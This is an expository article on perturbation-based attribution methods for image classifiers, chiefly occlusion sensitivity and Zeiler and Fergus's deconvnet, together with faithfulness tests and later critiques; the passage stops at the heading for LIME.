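# Occlusion sensitivity and other perturbation-based attribution methods for image models

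## What an attribution map claims to show

Perturbation-based attribution methods are used to find which parts of an input a machine-learning model responds to. An investigator alters one part of the input, runs the model again and attributes the change in the output to that part. For images, the result is usually a coloured overlay that is brightest where the alteration lowered the model's score most. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus gave the approach its best-known form, occlusion sensitivity, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square across photographs to learn whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. Engineers have since applied such methods to steering networks, object detectors and satellite images. People disagree about how much the overlays prove, partly because they take the same bright patch as evidence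 for different claims.

### The classifier and its accuracy

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The function returns one score for every class in the training data ("dog", "horse", "lighthouse"), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many models convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Developers start with a network that has adjustable parameters and tune these on labelled training images until the scores fit the labels, so reading the code doesn't reveal which pixels matter.

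Developers judge an image classifier mainly by its accuracy, the share of held-back test images that it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which pixels the classifier used to choose a label. The test images also tend to come from the same collection as the training images, so an accidental cue in one set will probably be in the other.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, and both recognised horses with high accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the older classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag markedly lowered that classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto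 a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". A cue like this is called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers meant the model to learn.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They masked each image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until 5 per cent of the pixels remained. The network, ResNet20, had an accuracy of 92.52 per cent on whole images and 92.48 per cent on these remnants. Four people labelled such remnants with an average accuracy of 19.2 per cent. Because the masking was designed to keep the network's confidence high, the results show that 5 per cent of an image's pixels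 can be enough for the network to classify it, but not that the network ignores the other 95 per cent when they are present.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can depend on different pixels. Carter and colleagues also trained several copies of a second network, ResNet18, on the same data from different random starting points, and the copies averaged about 95 per cent accuracy. But where one copy scored 94.8 per cent on a set of remnants, another scored only 25.8 per cent on the same set.

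### Attribution and the occlusion formula

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one output of a model. Drawn over the image, the scores form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, heatmap or relevance map. In occlusion sensitivity the parts are square patches. Write *f*(*x*) for the score that the model gives to the chosen class on image *x*. The attribution of patch *p* is then

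*R*(*p*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced by a fill).

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog and a cat on a lawn. Placing a grey square over the dog's head lowers the probability to 0.35, so that patch gets an attribution of 0.55. A square over the grass lowers it to 0.88, for an attribution of 0.02. A square over the cat raises it to 0.95, for an attribution of −0.05. Negative values need care when the output is a probability, since one class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Covering the cat may have left the raw "dog" score unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw class scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

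Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind perturbation-based attribution to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. They count 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features and describe each by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarises the results. Occlusion sensitivity is about as simple as possible in all three respects, since it replaces features with a constant, examines the prediction and removes one patch at a time.

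The user still has to choose three settings, each of which affects the map. One is the fill, which replaces the covered pixels because the network needs a number in every position. Common fills are grey, black and a blurred copy of the image, and some researchers have a generative model paint in new content. Papers often call the fill the baseline and write it as zero, which can mislead. Many developers first shift the pixel values so that their average is zero, in which case zero means an average colour, not black.

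Patch size affects the map because the score does not change in proportion to the number of pixels covered. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares maps of one photograph made with occluding squares of several sizes. Only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject. A small square may leave enough of the object visible that the score barely changes, but enlarging the square to hide more evidence makes the map coarser.

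Stride is the distance in pixels between successive positions of the patch, and it largely determines how many times the model must run. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, used patches of 32 by 32 pixels with a stride of 16. On an image 224 pixels wide, that makes 13 positions in each direction, or 169 runs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a window of 64 by 64 pixels with a stride of 8, which takes 441 runs. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs.

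### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods instead measure the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. These derivatives are the pixel weights in a linear function that approximates the score close to the given image. Simonyan and colleagues computed them all in a single backward pass through the network, took their absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels. Their map shows which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most. A derivative gives the effect of a minute change to the image, and the effect of removing the pixel can be quite different. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore goes beyond the mathematics when it describes such a pixel as one that the network is "looking at".

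Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show that derivatives can rank inputs differently from removal. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, removing the first reduces the final capital by $105,000, while removing the second reduces it by only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because derivatives show where to put the next dollar and removal shows how much each existing investment contributes to the total.

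The two quantities are nevertheless related. Ancona and colleagues show that setting a single feature to zero gives an attribution equal to the feature's value times the average derivative of the score between zero and that value. The gradient is the slope at the feature's actual value only. If the score has levelled off there, the gradient is near zero even though removing the feature would sharply lower the score.

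Perturbation methods require only the ability to run the model repeatedly, without the access to its internals that gradient methods need. Samek and colleagues point out that occlusion therefore works on models that are not differentiable and on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an online service. But occlusion is slower than some methods that use the internals. On VGG-16, a widely used network, they obtained 2.4 occlusion maps a second, compared with 204.1 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the layers.

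### What a bright region may support

People take a bright region on an occlusion map as support for any of these statements:

- The output changes if someone alters this region in this way.
- The model uses the object shown there.
- The model will behave well on new images.

Occlusion directly measures only the effect of the alteration. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, stress that the result holds only for "the exact subset and modification" of the input and may not carry over to other changes.

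Concluding that the model uses the object requires more evidence. A patch over a horse's head also covers some sky and perhaps a bridle, and the fill adds edges that were not in the photograph. Further experiments can separate these possible causes, for instance by covering only the background or moving the suspected cue to another picture. The Ferrari experiment is persuasive because adding the tag to another picture also produced "horse", as expected if the tag had produced the original label.

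Dark regions are just as easy to misread. Suppose a horse's head and its legs are each enough for a high score. Covering either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both receive zero attribution, even though covering both would sharply lower the score. Ancona and colleagues proved a general form of this limit for occlusion and four gradient-based methods. Unless the model behaves linearly, the attributions for some set of features will not add up to the change in score when that set is removed.

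How well a model works on new images depends on the images as well as the model. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to count but was responding to its questioners' reactions. A model that recognises boats by water or huskies by snow can do well on its test set, but the paper expects it to fail on a boat on a trailer or a husky on bare ground. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found the same problem in models trained without labels. Other developers build on these models, so one shortcut may pass into many later systems. If a map of a horse photograph highlights a copyright tag, that is good reason to worry about the model, but a map that highlights the horse is a much weaker reason for confidence, because it covers only one photograph and one kind of alteration.

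### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches what the model uses, whereas plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. In one of Carter and colleagues' examples, pixels from the plate and the table were enough for a network to recognise "pizza" with at least 90 per cent confidence. If a network relies on such pixels, a faithful map will look wrong. Comparing a map with outlines that people have drawn around the object does not measure faithfulness, because it would penalise a map that correctly identified the road as a cause of the label "car", as Petsiuk and colleagues observe.

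Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a map against. Samek and colleagues note that an expert could write one down only by already understanding how the network decides. The usual substitute is the deletion test, in which the tester removes pixels in order of their rank in the map, highest first, and records the class score after each step. If removing the top tenth lowers the "goldfish" score from 0.9 to 0.2, those pixels matter to the score. If the score falls only to 0.85, the pixels that matter are probably ranked lower. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the test, and a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map raises the score quickly and produces a large area under the curve.

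Both tests also perturb the image, and their results can be over-interpreted in the same way as the maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps and adds them into a coarse heatmap. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order, and the paper concludes that this confirms the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The result shows that blurring this region lowers the score faster than blurring pixels at random, but not whether the network responds to the hand's shape, its colour or something next to it.

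The tests can also contradict each other. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, deletion gave areas of 0.356 and 0.340 for two sets of maps and 0.225 for random removal, so the maps did worse than chance. On insertion, they did better. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of diseased texture remains after one compact area is removed, and it treats insertion as the more informative test here. That may well be right, but choosing between tests after seeing the results is less convincing. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and does not rank methods by it alone.

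An attribution method can get a good deletion score by finding the pixels where the network is easiest to disrupt, without identifying the whole pattern behind the label. Samek and colleagues saw this when they tested Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. After losing 10 per cent of its pixels, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its score from the network but still looked almost intact to a person. Occlusion maps did not show this behaviour in the same comparison.

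### Off-distribution inputs

An off-distribution input differs from the model's training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is often an example. Petsiuk and colleagues describe another that can arise during an insertion test. If the first pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon with high confidence, even though the original photograph contains no balloon. In the occlusion formula, a fall in the score may therefore reflect either the loss of what the patch covered or the model's response to the fill. Experiments have since shown that fills do distort maps.

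No single fill suits every purpose. Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion tests from a blurred canvas because blur introduces fewer sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant value instead, since a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred area using its surroundings. The choice of fill can change a study's conclusions. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the two best methods under deletion, but which one ranked first depended on the fill. The study's later experiments used attention masking, which excludes the removed regions from the network's internal computation and so needs no fill. Attention masking works only on attention-based networks and requires access to the model's internals, which occlusion otherwise doesn't need.

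## Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet and grey-square experiments

In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues won the ImageNet competition, which has a training set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top-5 error rate, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five highest-scoring classes, was 16.4 per cent, against 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. Nobody could explain in any detail why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus, then at New York University, argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without an explanation developers could improve such networks only by trial and error. They used a deconvnet to project activity inside the network back to the pixels, and a grey square to test which pixels the output depends on.

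### Forerunners

Removing part of an input to see what changes was already an established idea. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko scored each feature of an input by the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature takes other values. If a model gives a loan applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying, and the average falls to 0.6 when other incomes replace the applicant's own, income gets a score of 0.2. Averaging over several values avoids having to choose a single replacement value.

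Psychologists had tried something similar on people. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique that hides a picture behind a mask and reveals it only through randomly placed holes. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) used it with 45 students, who looked at faces through a mid-grey mask and judged the person's identity, gender or expression. The program adjusted the number of holes until each student was right 75 per cent of the time. Each location's score was the proportion of answers that were correct when it was visible. At the finest level of detail, students used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a person, but mainly the mouth to judge expression.

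Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, objected that people may use a fragmented picture differently from a whole one. If a face has several features that are each sufficient, a person might normally rely on one or two. When a mask covers part of the face, that person has to use whichever feature is showing, so over many trials all of them will appear important. Murray and Gold also tested observers on figures made of notched discs, which people tend to perceive as a square, and found that the mask could drastically change their strategies. Researchers later raised much the same objection to occluding images for neural networks.

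### How the deconvnet works

Zeiler and Fergus studied networks with eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under each filter by the filter's weights and sums the products. The sums for one filter form a grid called a feature map, and each number in the grid is an activation. The network then sets negative activations to zero, an operation called a ReLU. After some layers it also applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

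The grid makes a first-layer filter easy to inspect, because its weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as a tiny picture. A filter in the fifth layer applies to the output of the fourth, so its weights do not correspond to any picture. The deconvnet gets round this by running the layers backwards for one particular image:

1. Run the image through the network and record, for every pooling neighbourhood, the position of the largest value. These records are the "switches".
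2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded and filling the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
4. Rectify, by setting any negative values to zero.
5. Filter with the transposed weights. Where the forward filter gathered many values into one, this step spreads one value over many positions in proportion to the same weights.
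6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an image.

Suppose a pooling neighbourhood holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 3. Pooling passes on the 5, and the switch records that it came from the top right. If the value coming back down is 0.8, the deconvnet puts 0.8 in the top right and zeros in the other three places. The reversal is only approximate because pooling discarded the 1, the 2 and the 3. The switches preserve where things were in the photograph, which matters in later criticism of the method.

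The procedure is close to computing a gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues also pointed out in 2013. The only differences are that the deconvnet skips a normalisation step and handles the ReLU differently. A gradient calculation blocks the backward signal wherever the forward input to the ReLU was negative. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative. If the forward input was −2 and the backward signal is 3, the gradient method passes 0 and the deconvnet passes 3. If the forward input was 2 and the backward signal is −3, the gradient method passes −3 and the deconvnet passes 0. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a third rule, guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in both cases.

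Zeiler and Fergus report in a footnote that they also tried the forward rule, which gave "significantly less clear" pictures. But a clearer picture is not necessarily more faithful, and a deconvnet image has no definition as simple and exact as a gradient's.

For each feature map they displayed, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation set of 50,000 held-back photographs and projected each one down to pixels. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine source patches for one fifth-layer feature map had little obviously in common, but the projections showed grass in the background of each, which suggested that the map responded to the grass and not to the objects in front of it.

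### Faults in the first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the design of Krizhevsky's network, after finding two faults in its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled at too few points turns into a false coarse one. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride, which moved the filters 4 pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The pictures of both layers then looked cleaner, and the network made fewer errors on the validation images.

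| Single network | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of Krizhevsky's network | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Revised network | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Revised network with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

The revision lowered top-1 error by 2.1 percentage points and top-5 error by 1.6. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong unless the correct label has the highest score.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from using the deconvnet. The first-layer fault was visible in the filters themselves, so only the second-layer fault needed a projection. The revised network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky's network had sparse ones because his team had split it between two graphics processors. The reported results do not separate the effects of these changes. Enlarging the middle layers, which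 no picture had suggested, lowered top-5 error by a further half a percentage point. The experiment is decent evidence that inspecting the layers can prompt a useful change, but the lower error rates don't confirm that every deconvnet image accurately represents its feature.

### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to study features inside the network and the grey square to study the final classification. At each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

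Zeiler and Fergus show results for three images. The first image shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and also lowered the activity of the strongest feature map, whose projection showed the face. The top label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible.

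The change of label shows that "tennis ball" was the best remaining candidate once the face was covered, but not whether the ball had raised or lowered the "Pomeranian" score in the original image. Suppose the raw scores are 6 for "Pomeranian" and 4 for "tennis ball", and consider only these two classes. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If covering the face lowers the "Pomeranian" score to 3, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.73. The probability of "tennis ball" rises sixfold although its raw score has not changed.

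The second photograph is labelled "car wheel". Its strongest fifth-layer feature responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. The third shows an Afghan hound among several other objects. Here the strongest feature picked out faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps. The fifth layer has 256 of them, which together supply 9,216 numbers to the layers above. A feature can be very active and still have little weight in the score for a particular class. Looking only at the strongest feature in the car photograph would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier was relying mainly on the text.

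### The cost of a map

The paper gives no size for the grey square and no stride, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly from its description. The cost under any given setting is simple to calculate. For an image *W* pixels wide, a square *s* pixels wide and a stride *t*, the number of positions along one side is

(*W* − *s*) / *t* + 1.

The number of runs is the square of the number of positions along each side of the image. On a 224-pixel image, halving the stride of a 32-pixel square from 16 to 8 pixels raises the number of positions along each side from 13 to 25, and the number of runs from 169 to 625. Moving the square one pixel at a time would take 193 positions along each side, or 37,249 runs. Each map also needs one run on the uncovered image for comparison.

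The 625-run version would take more than 31 million runs on all 50,000 validation images, but a smaller study would have been feasible in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 70 passes through the 1.3 million training images in about 12 days on one graphics card, or roughly four hours a pass. A thousand images at 625 runs each come to 625,000 runs, about half a pass. That would take around two hours at the training rate, and probably less, since occlusion does not update any weights. Computing time therefore does not explain why the paper shows only three photographs.

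### Does the model localise objects?

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". The three photographs support the narrower claim that, in each one, a grey square lowers the probability of the correct class much more over some region of the labelled object than it does elsewhere. The tennis ball adds some support, because the network switched to the label of another object in the picture. If the square had merely disrupted the classification, the new label could have been anything.

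Three examples can show that a network sometimes depends on the object, but they cannot rule out that it depends on the background in a large share of images. Zeiler and Fergus don't explain how they chose the three photographs, and people usually choose illustrations because they are clear. Even with a random choice, if the network depended on the object in only half of all images, it would do so in all three photographs one time in eight. If it did so in 37 per cent of images, this would still happen about one time in 20.

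The design also makes reliance on the background hard to detect. A 32-pixel square covers 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image, which can be enough to hide a dog's face but not a lawn. If grass contributes to the score and covers half the picture, the square will always leave most of it visible, and the score may barely change. A fairer comparison would cover the whole background in one run and the whole object in another. The deconvnet pictures give a reason to try this, since Zeiler and Fergus used them to find a fifth-layer feature that seemed to respond to background grass.

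"Localizing" is also too strong a word for what the experiment shows. The classifier outputs a label but no position. An investigator can use the square's position to work out where the important pixels are, but this does not establish that the network represents the object's location in any form it could output. Zeiler and Fergus later write more cautiously that the model is highly sensitive to local structure and "is not just using broad scene context". The three examples fit this claim better, provided it is limited to those images.

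### Matching eyes and noses

The 2013 preprint of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* contains a second occlusion experiment, which the 2014 conference version leaves out. It tests whether the network has learned to treat the same part of different objects, such as the left eyes of two dogs, in a similar way, although nobody programmed it to do so.

Zeiler and Fergus randomly drew five photographs of dogs facing the camera. They covered the left eye in all five, then the right eye, then the nose, and finally random parts of the dog. For each image *i*, they took the vector of features *x*ᵢ at a chosen layer and subtracted the vector for the covered version. They kept only the sign of each difference, which shows whether covering the part raised or lowered that feature. Then they compared every pair of images and counted the features whose signs differed. A low count means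 that covering the part changed the features consistently across the dogs.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the scores for eyes and noses are clearly lower than those for random parts, although the ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap slightly. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts. At layer 7, the gap almost disappears. They suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds, which would make the effect of covering an eye differ from one dog to the next.

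The experiment does not rule out another explanation, which is that dogs photographed from the front tend to have their eyes and nose in similar places in the picture. Layer 5 still has a spatial grid, so covering the left eye in each picture would mostly change the same cells. Covering random parts would often change different cells, and the signs would disagree more even if the network did not represent eyes at all. Layer 7 is fully connected and has no grid, so the gap should shrink there under this explanation, as it did. To separate the two explanations, Zeiler and Fergus could have covered the same position in every picture regardless of what was there, or shifted the photographs so that the eyes no longer lined up. With five dogs and no such control, the result is only suggestive.

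### Using occlusion to check the deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check the deconvnet itself. In the three test photographs, a feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in its deconvnet image. They took this as proof that the image "genuinely corresponds" to the structure that stimulates the map, and as validation of the other deconvnet images in the paper.

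The check is sensible because the two methods work differently and could have disagreed, but it tests only whether the deconvnet image is in roughly the right place. A plain crop of the photograph around the dog's face would pass just as well, since covering that area lowers the activity regardless of how the deconvnet depicts it. The grey square is also too coarse to confirm finer details, such as the exaggerated eyes and noses that Zeiler and Fergus point out in some projections. A harder test would have taken the deconvnet images of two feature maps in the same photograph and checked whether each predicted its own map's response better than the other's.

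### Later analyses of the deconvnet

Researchers have since compared deconvnet images for different features and classes, and the results are unfavourable to the method. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that a deconvnet image depends on both the activation the user selects and the switches, which come from the photograph and stay the same whichever activation is selected. If the image describes the selected activation, it should change when the user selects a different one.

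To test this, they recorded the switches for a photograph of a house in AlexNet (Krizhevsky's network) and held them fixed. They ran the deconvnet from the most active unit, a randomly chosen unit, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially those from deeper layers. The size of the visible area varied with depth because units at different layers can receive input from different amounts of the photograph.

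They also measured how well such images pick out the main object. The test used 4,276 photographs in which people had outlined the foreground, and a standard segmentation program turned each map into an outline. They divided the overlap between the two outlines by the total area the outlines cover together. Deconvnet images from AlexNet scored 48.3 per cent on this measure, gradient maps scored 57.1 per cent, and the same blurry blob placed in the middle of every photograph scored 46.3 per cent. The deconvnet classified 75.9 per cent of pixels correctly, which was worse than the blob's 79.0 per cent. But these images came from the last layer before the class probabilities, while Zeiler and Fergus had mostly displayed convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that their deconvnet images looked less sharp than the originals, and that they could not obtain the original network to find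 out why.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the selected unit matters so little. They began with a small network whose weights are random. Let *y* be a patch of the photograph, *w* a filter, and *v* the weight that connects the filter's output to the chosen class. With max pooling, the deconvnet image at that patch is approximately proportional to

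the sum of max(*v*, 0) × *w* over all filters for which *w* · *y* > 0.

The condition *w* · *y* > 0 means that the filter responded positively to the patch. It comes from the switches, because pooling usually selects positions where a filter responded over those where the ReLU output zero. Each filter in the sum therefore points at least partly in the direction of the patch. The filters' other components are random and largely cancel when there are many filters. The factor max(*v*, 0) is never negative, so it cannot reverse any filter. The sum is therefore roughly a multiple of *y*, the original patch, and is the same for every class. In a gradient map the factor is *v* itself, which is negative about half the time, so the contributions cancel and leave noise.

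The approximation is rougher for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation. Pooling sometimes selects positions where the filter did not respond and skips positions where it did. Nie and colleagues suggest this mismatch explains the odd texture in deconvnet images. The mismatch also means that adding more filters would not make the copy perfect.

Training changes the result. Trained first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more patches. The deconvnet then recovers only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues argue that this selection of patches is nearly the same for every class, because the units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have very similar distributions of weights. This argument relies on an approximation and on the weights of two units they examined, so it is weaker than the derivation for random weights.

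Their experiments on the trained network support the same conclusion. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. On average, the distance was much larger for gradient maps than for deconvnet images. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a good deal, while the deconvnet image stayed almost the same, as one would expect of a method that mostly redraws the photograph. The deconvnet also produced recognisable pictures from a version of VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class.

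The two papers agree about the deconvnet but disagree about gradient maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient maps also barely changed when they selected a different unit, whereas Nie and colleagues found large changes between classes. The papers used different networks and measured change differently. One compares displayed pictures, and the other calculates pixel distances over thousands of images.

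Neither paper repeats the original experiment exactly. Nie and colleagues varied the class at the output, but Zeiler and Fergus usually projected one activation from a convolutional layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi came closer to testing that. The nine photographs chosen for each feature map also remain informative, even without the projections. They activated that map more strongly than any others in the validation set, so whatever they have in common is a fair clue to what the map responds to.

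The grass example is more vulnerable to the criticism. The nine patches had little obviously in common, and the idea that the feature map responded to grass came from the projections. If a deconvnet image mostly depends on the photograph and the switches, grass could appear in it without having excited the feature map. A fairly simple occlusion test could settle this by covering the grass in each of the nine photographs, then the objects in front of it, and comparing how far the map's activity falls.

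## LIME, RISE, learned masks and Shapley values

Zeiler and Fergus's method covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square. It can therefore miss cues when any one of them is enough to keep the score high, and the grey itself may affect the score. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers published five methods that change the fill, the regions covered together, or the way the results are combined.

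### Two cues and two models

Suppose a photograph contains two cues, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when covered. An "either" model needs only one cue and gives the score 0.1 + 0.8 max(*a*, *b*). A "both" model needs both cues and gives the score 0.1 + 0.8*ab*.

| Visible cues | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

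On the "either" model, covering one cue doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives each cue an attribution of 0, even though covering both would lower the score by 0.8. On the "both" model, covering either cue lowers the score by 0.8, so each cue gets 0.8. The two attributions add up to 1.6, twice the largest possible drop in the score.

The problem with the "either" model is the choice of runs. Unless one square is large enough to cover both cues, the user never sees the score of 0.1 and can't calculate it from the other scores.

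### Removal, output and summary

The framework of Covert and colleagues compares methods by how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarize the results. A method can replace the removed features with a constant, a blur or values drawn from other images. The output can be the score for one class or the model's error. The method then summarizes the results for many combinations of features as one score per feature, or as one set of important features.

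The function *v*(*S*) gives the watched quantity when only the features in the set *S* are visible. With *d* features, there are 2^*d* such sets. An image cut into 49 regions has about 563 trillion, so an attribution has to rely on a small selection of them. Occlusion uses 50: the set of all regions and the 49 sets that each leave out one region.

The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Occlusion and its five successors all analyze the model's prediction for a single image, so they differ mainly in how they remove parts of the image and how they summarize the effects.

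### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method of 2008 averages the prediction over several values of a missing feature. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to images. Pixels resemble their neighbours, so they drew replacements that suit the surroundings:

1. Choose a small square window and a slightly larger square around it.
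2. Draw new contents for the window from a statistical model of how such patches usually look, given the pixels in the surrounding border.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image, repeat with several draws, and average the class probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the original probability.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat. Each pixel's attribution is the average over all the windows that covered it.

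For step 4 they used the "weight of evidence", the fall in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the drawn contents restore cue *a* half the time. On the "both" model the average score is then 0.5, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 and *a* gets log₂ 9, or about 3.2. On the "either" model the score stays at 0.9 because *b* is still visible, so *a* gets 0 even with a more realistic fill.

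Zintgraf and colleagues compared their fill with patches copied from the same position in other photographs. The copied patches gave high attributions to pixels that were easily predictable from their neighbours, while their own fill produced maps more concentrated on the object. This makes the maps more plausible but does not establish that they are faithful to the network. With their fill, a pixel scores highly only if it affects the prediction and is hard to guess from the pixels around it. The middle of a zebra's flank may therefore score low even if the network relies on the stripes there, because the fill restores them.

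The maps also depended on which output was used. For a photograph of elephants, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps based on the raw class scores looked much alike, since the same features support all three classes. Maps based on the final probabilities highlighted the ears, which distinguished the top class from the other two. Both sets of maps can be correct, because the first shows evidence for a class and the second shows evidence for that class over the other classes.

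The method is slow. With a 10-pixel window and 10 draws at each position, a 224-pixel image requires running the network about 462,000 times. Zintgraf and colleagues report that it took an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG-16.

### How much to remove at once

Ancona and colleagues attribute the differences between their maps for small and large squares to the network's nonlinearity, meaning that the effect of removing several features together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, in each of the two-cue models, one square over both cues lowers the output by 0.8. When two smaller squares cover the cues one at a time, the drops add up to 0 in the "either" model and 1.6 in the "both" model.

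Zintgraf and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they varied the size of their window on AlexNet. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, but the resulting map was hard to read, especially the signs of the attributions. A window 10 pixels wide gave a smoother map, and very large windows gave a blurred one. They stress that the maps for larger windows were not simply averages of the maps for smaller ones.

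Both comparisons rest on a few displayed photographs, so they do not identify a best size. They are still good reason to report the size with every map and to try more than one. Even a well-chosen square can only cover neighbouring pixels. To cover a dog's face and tail together, it would have to cover most of the dog.

### LIME

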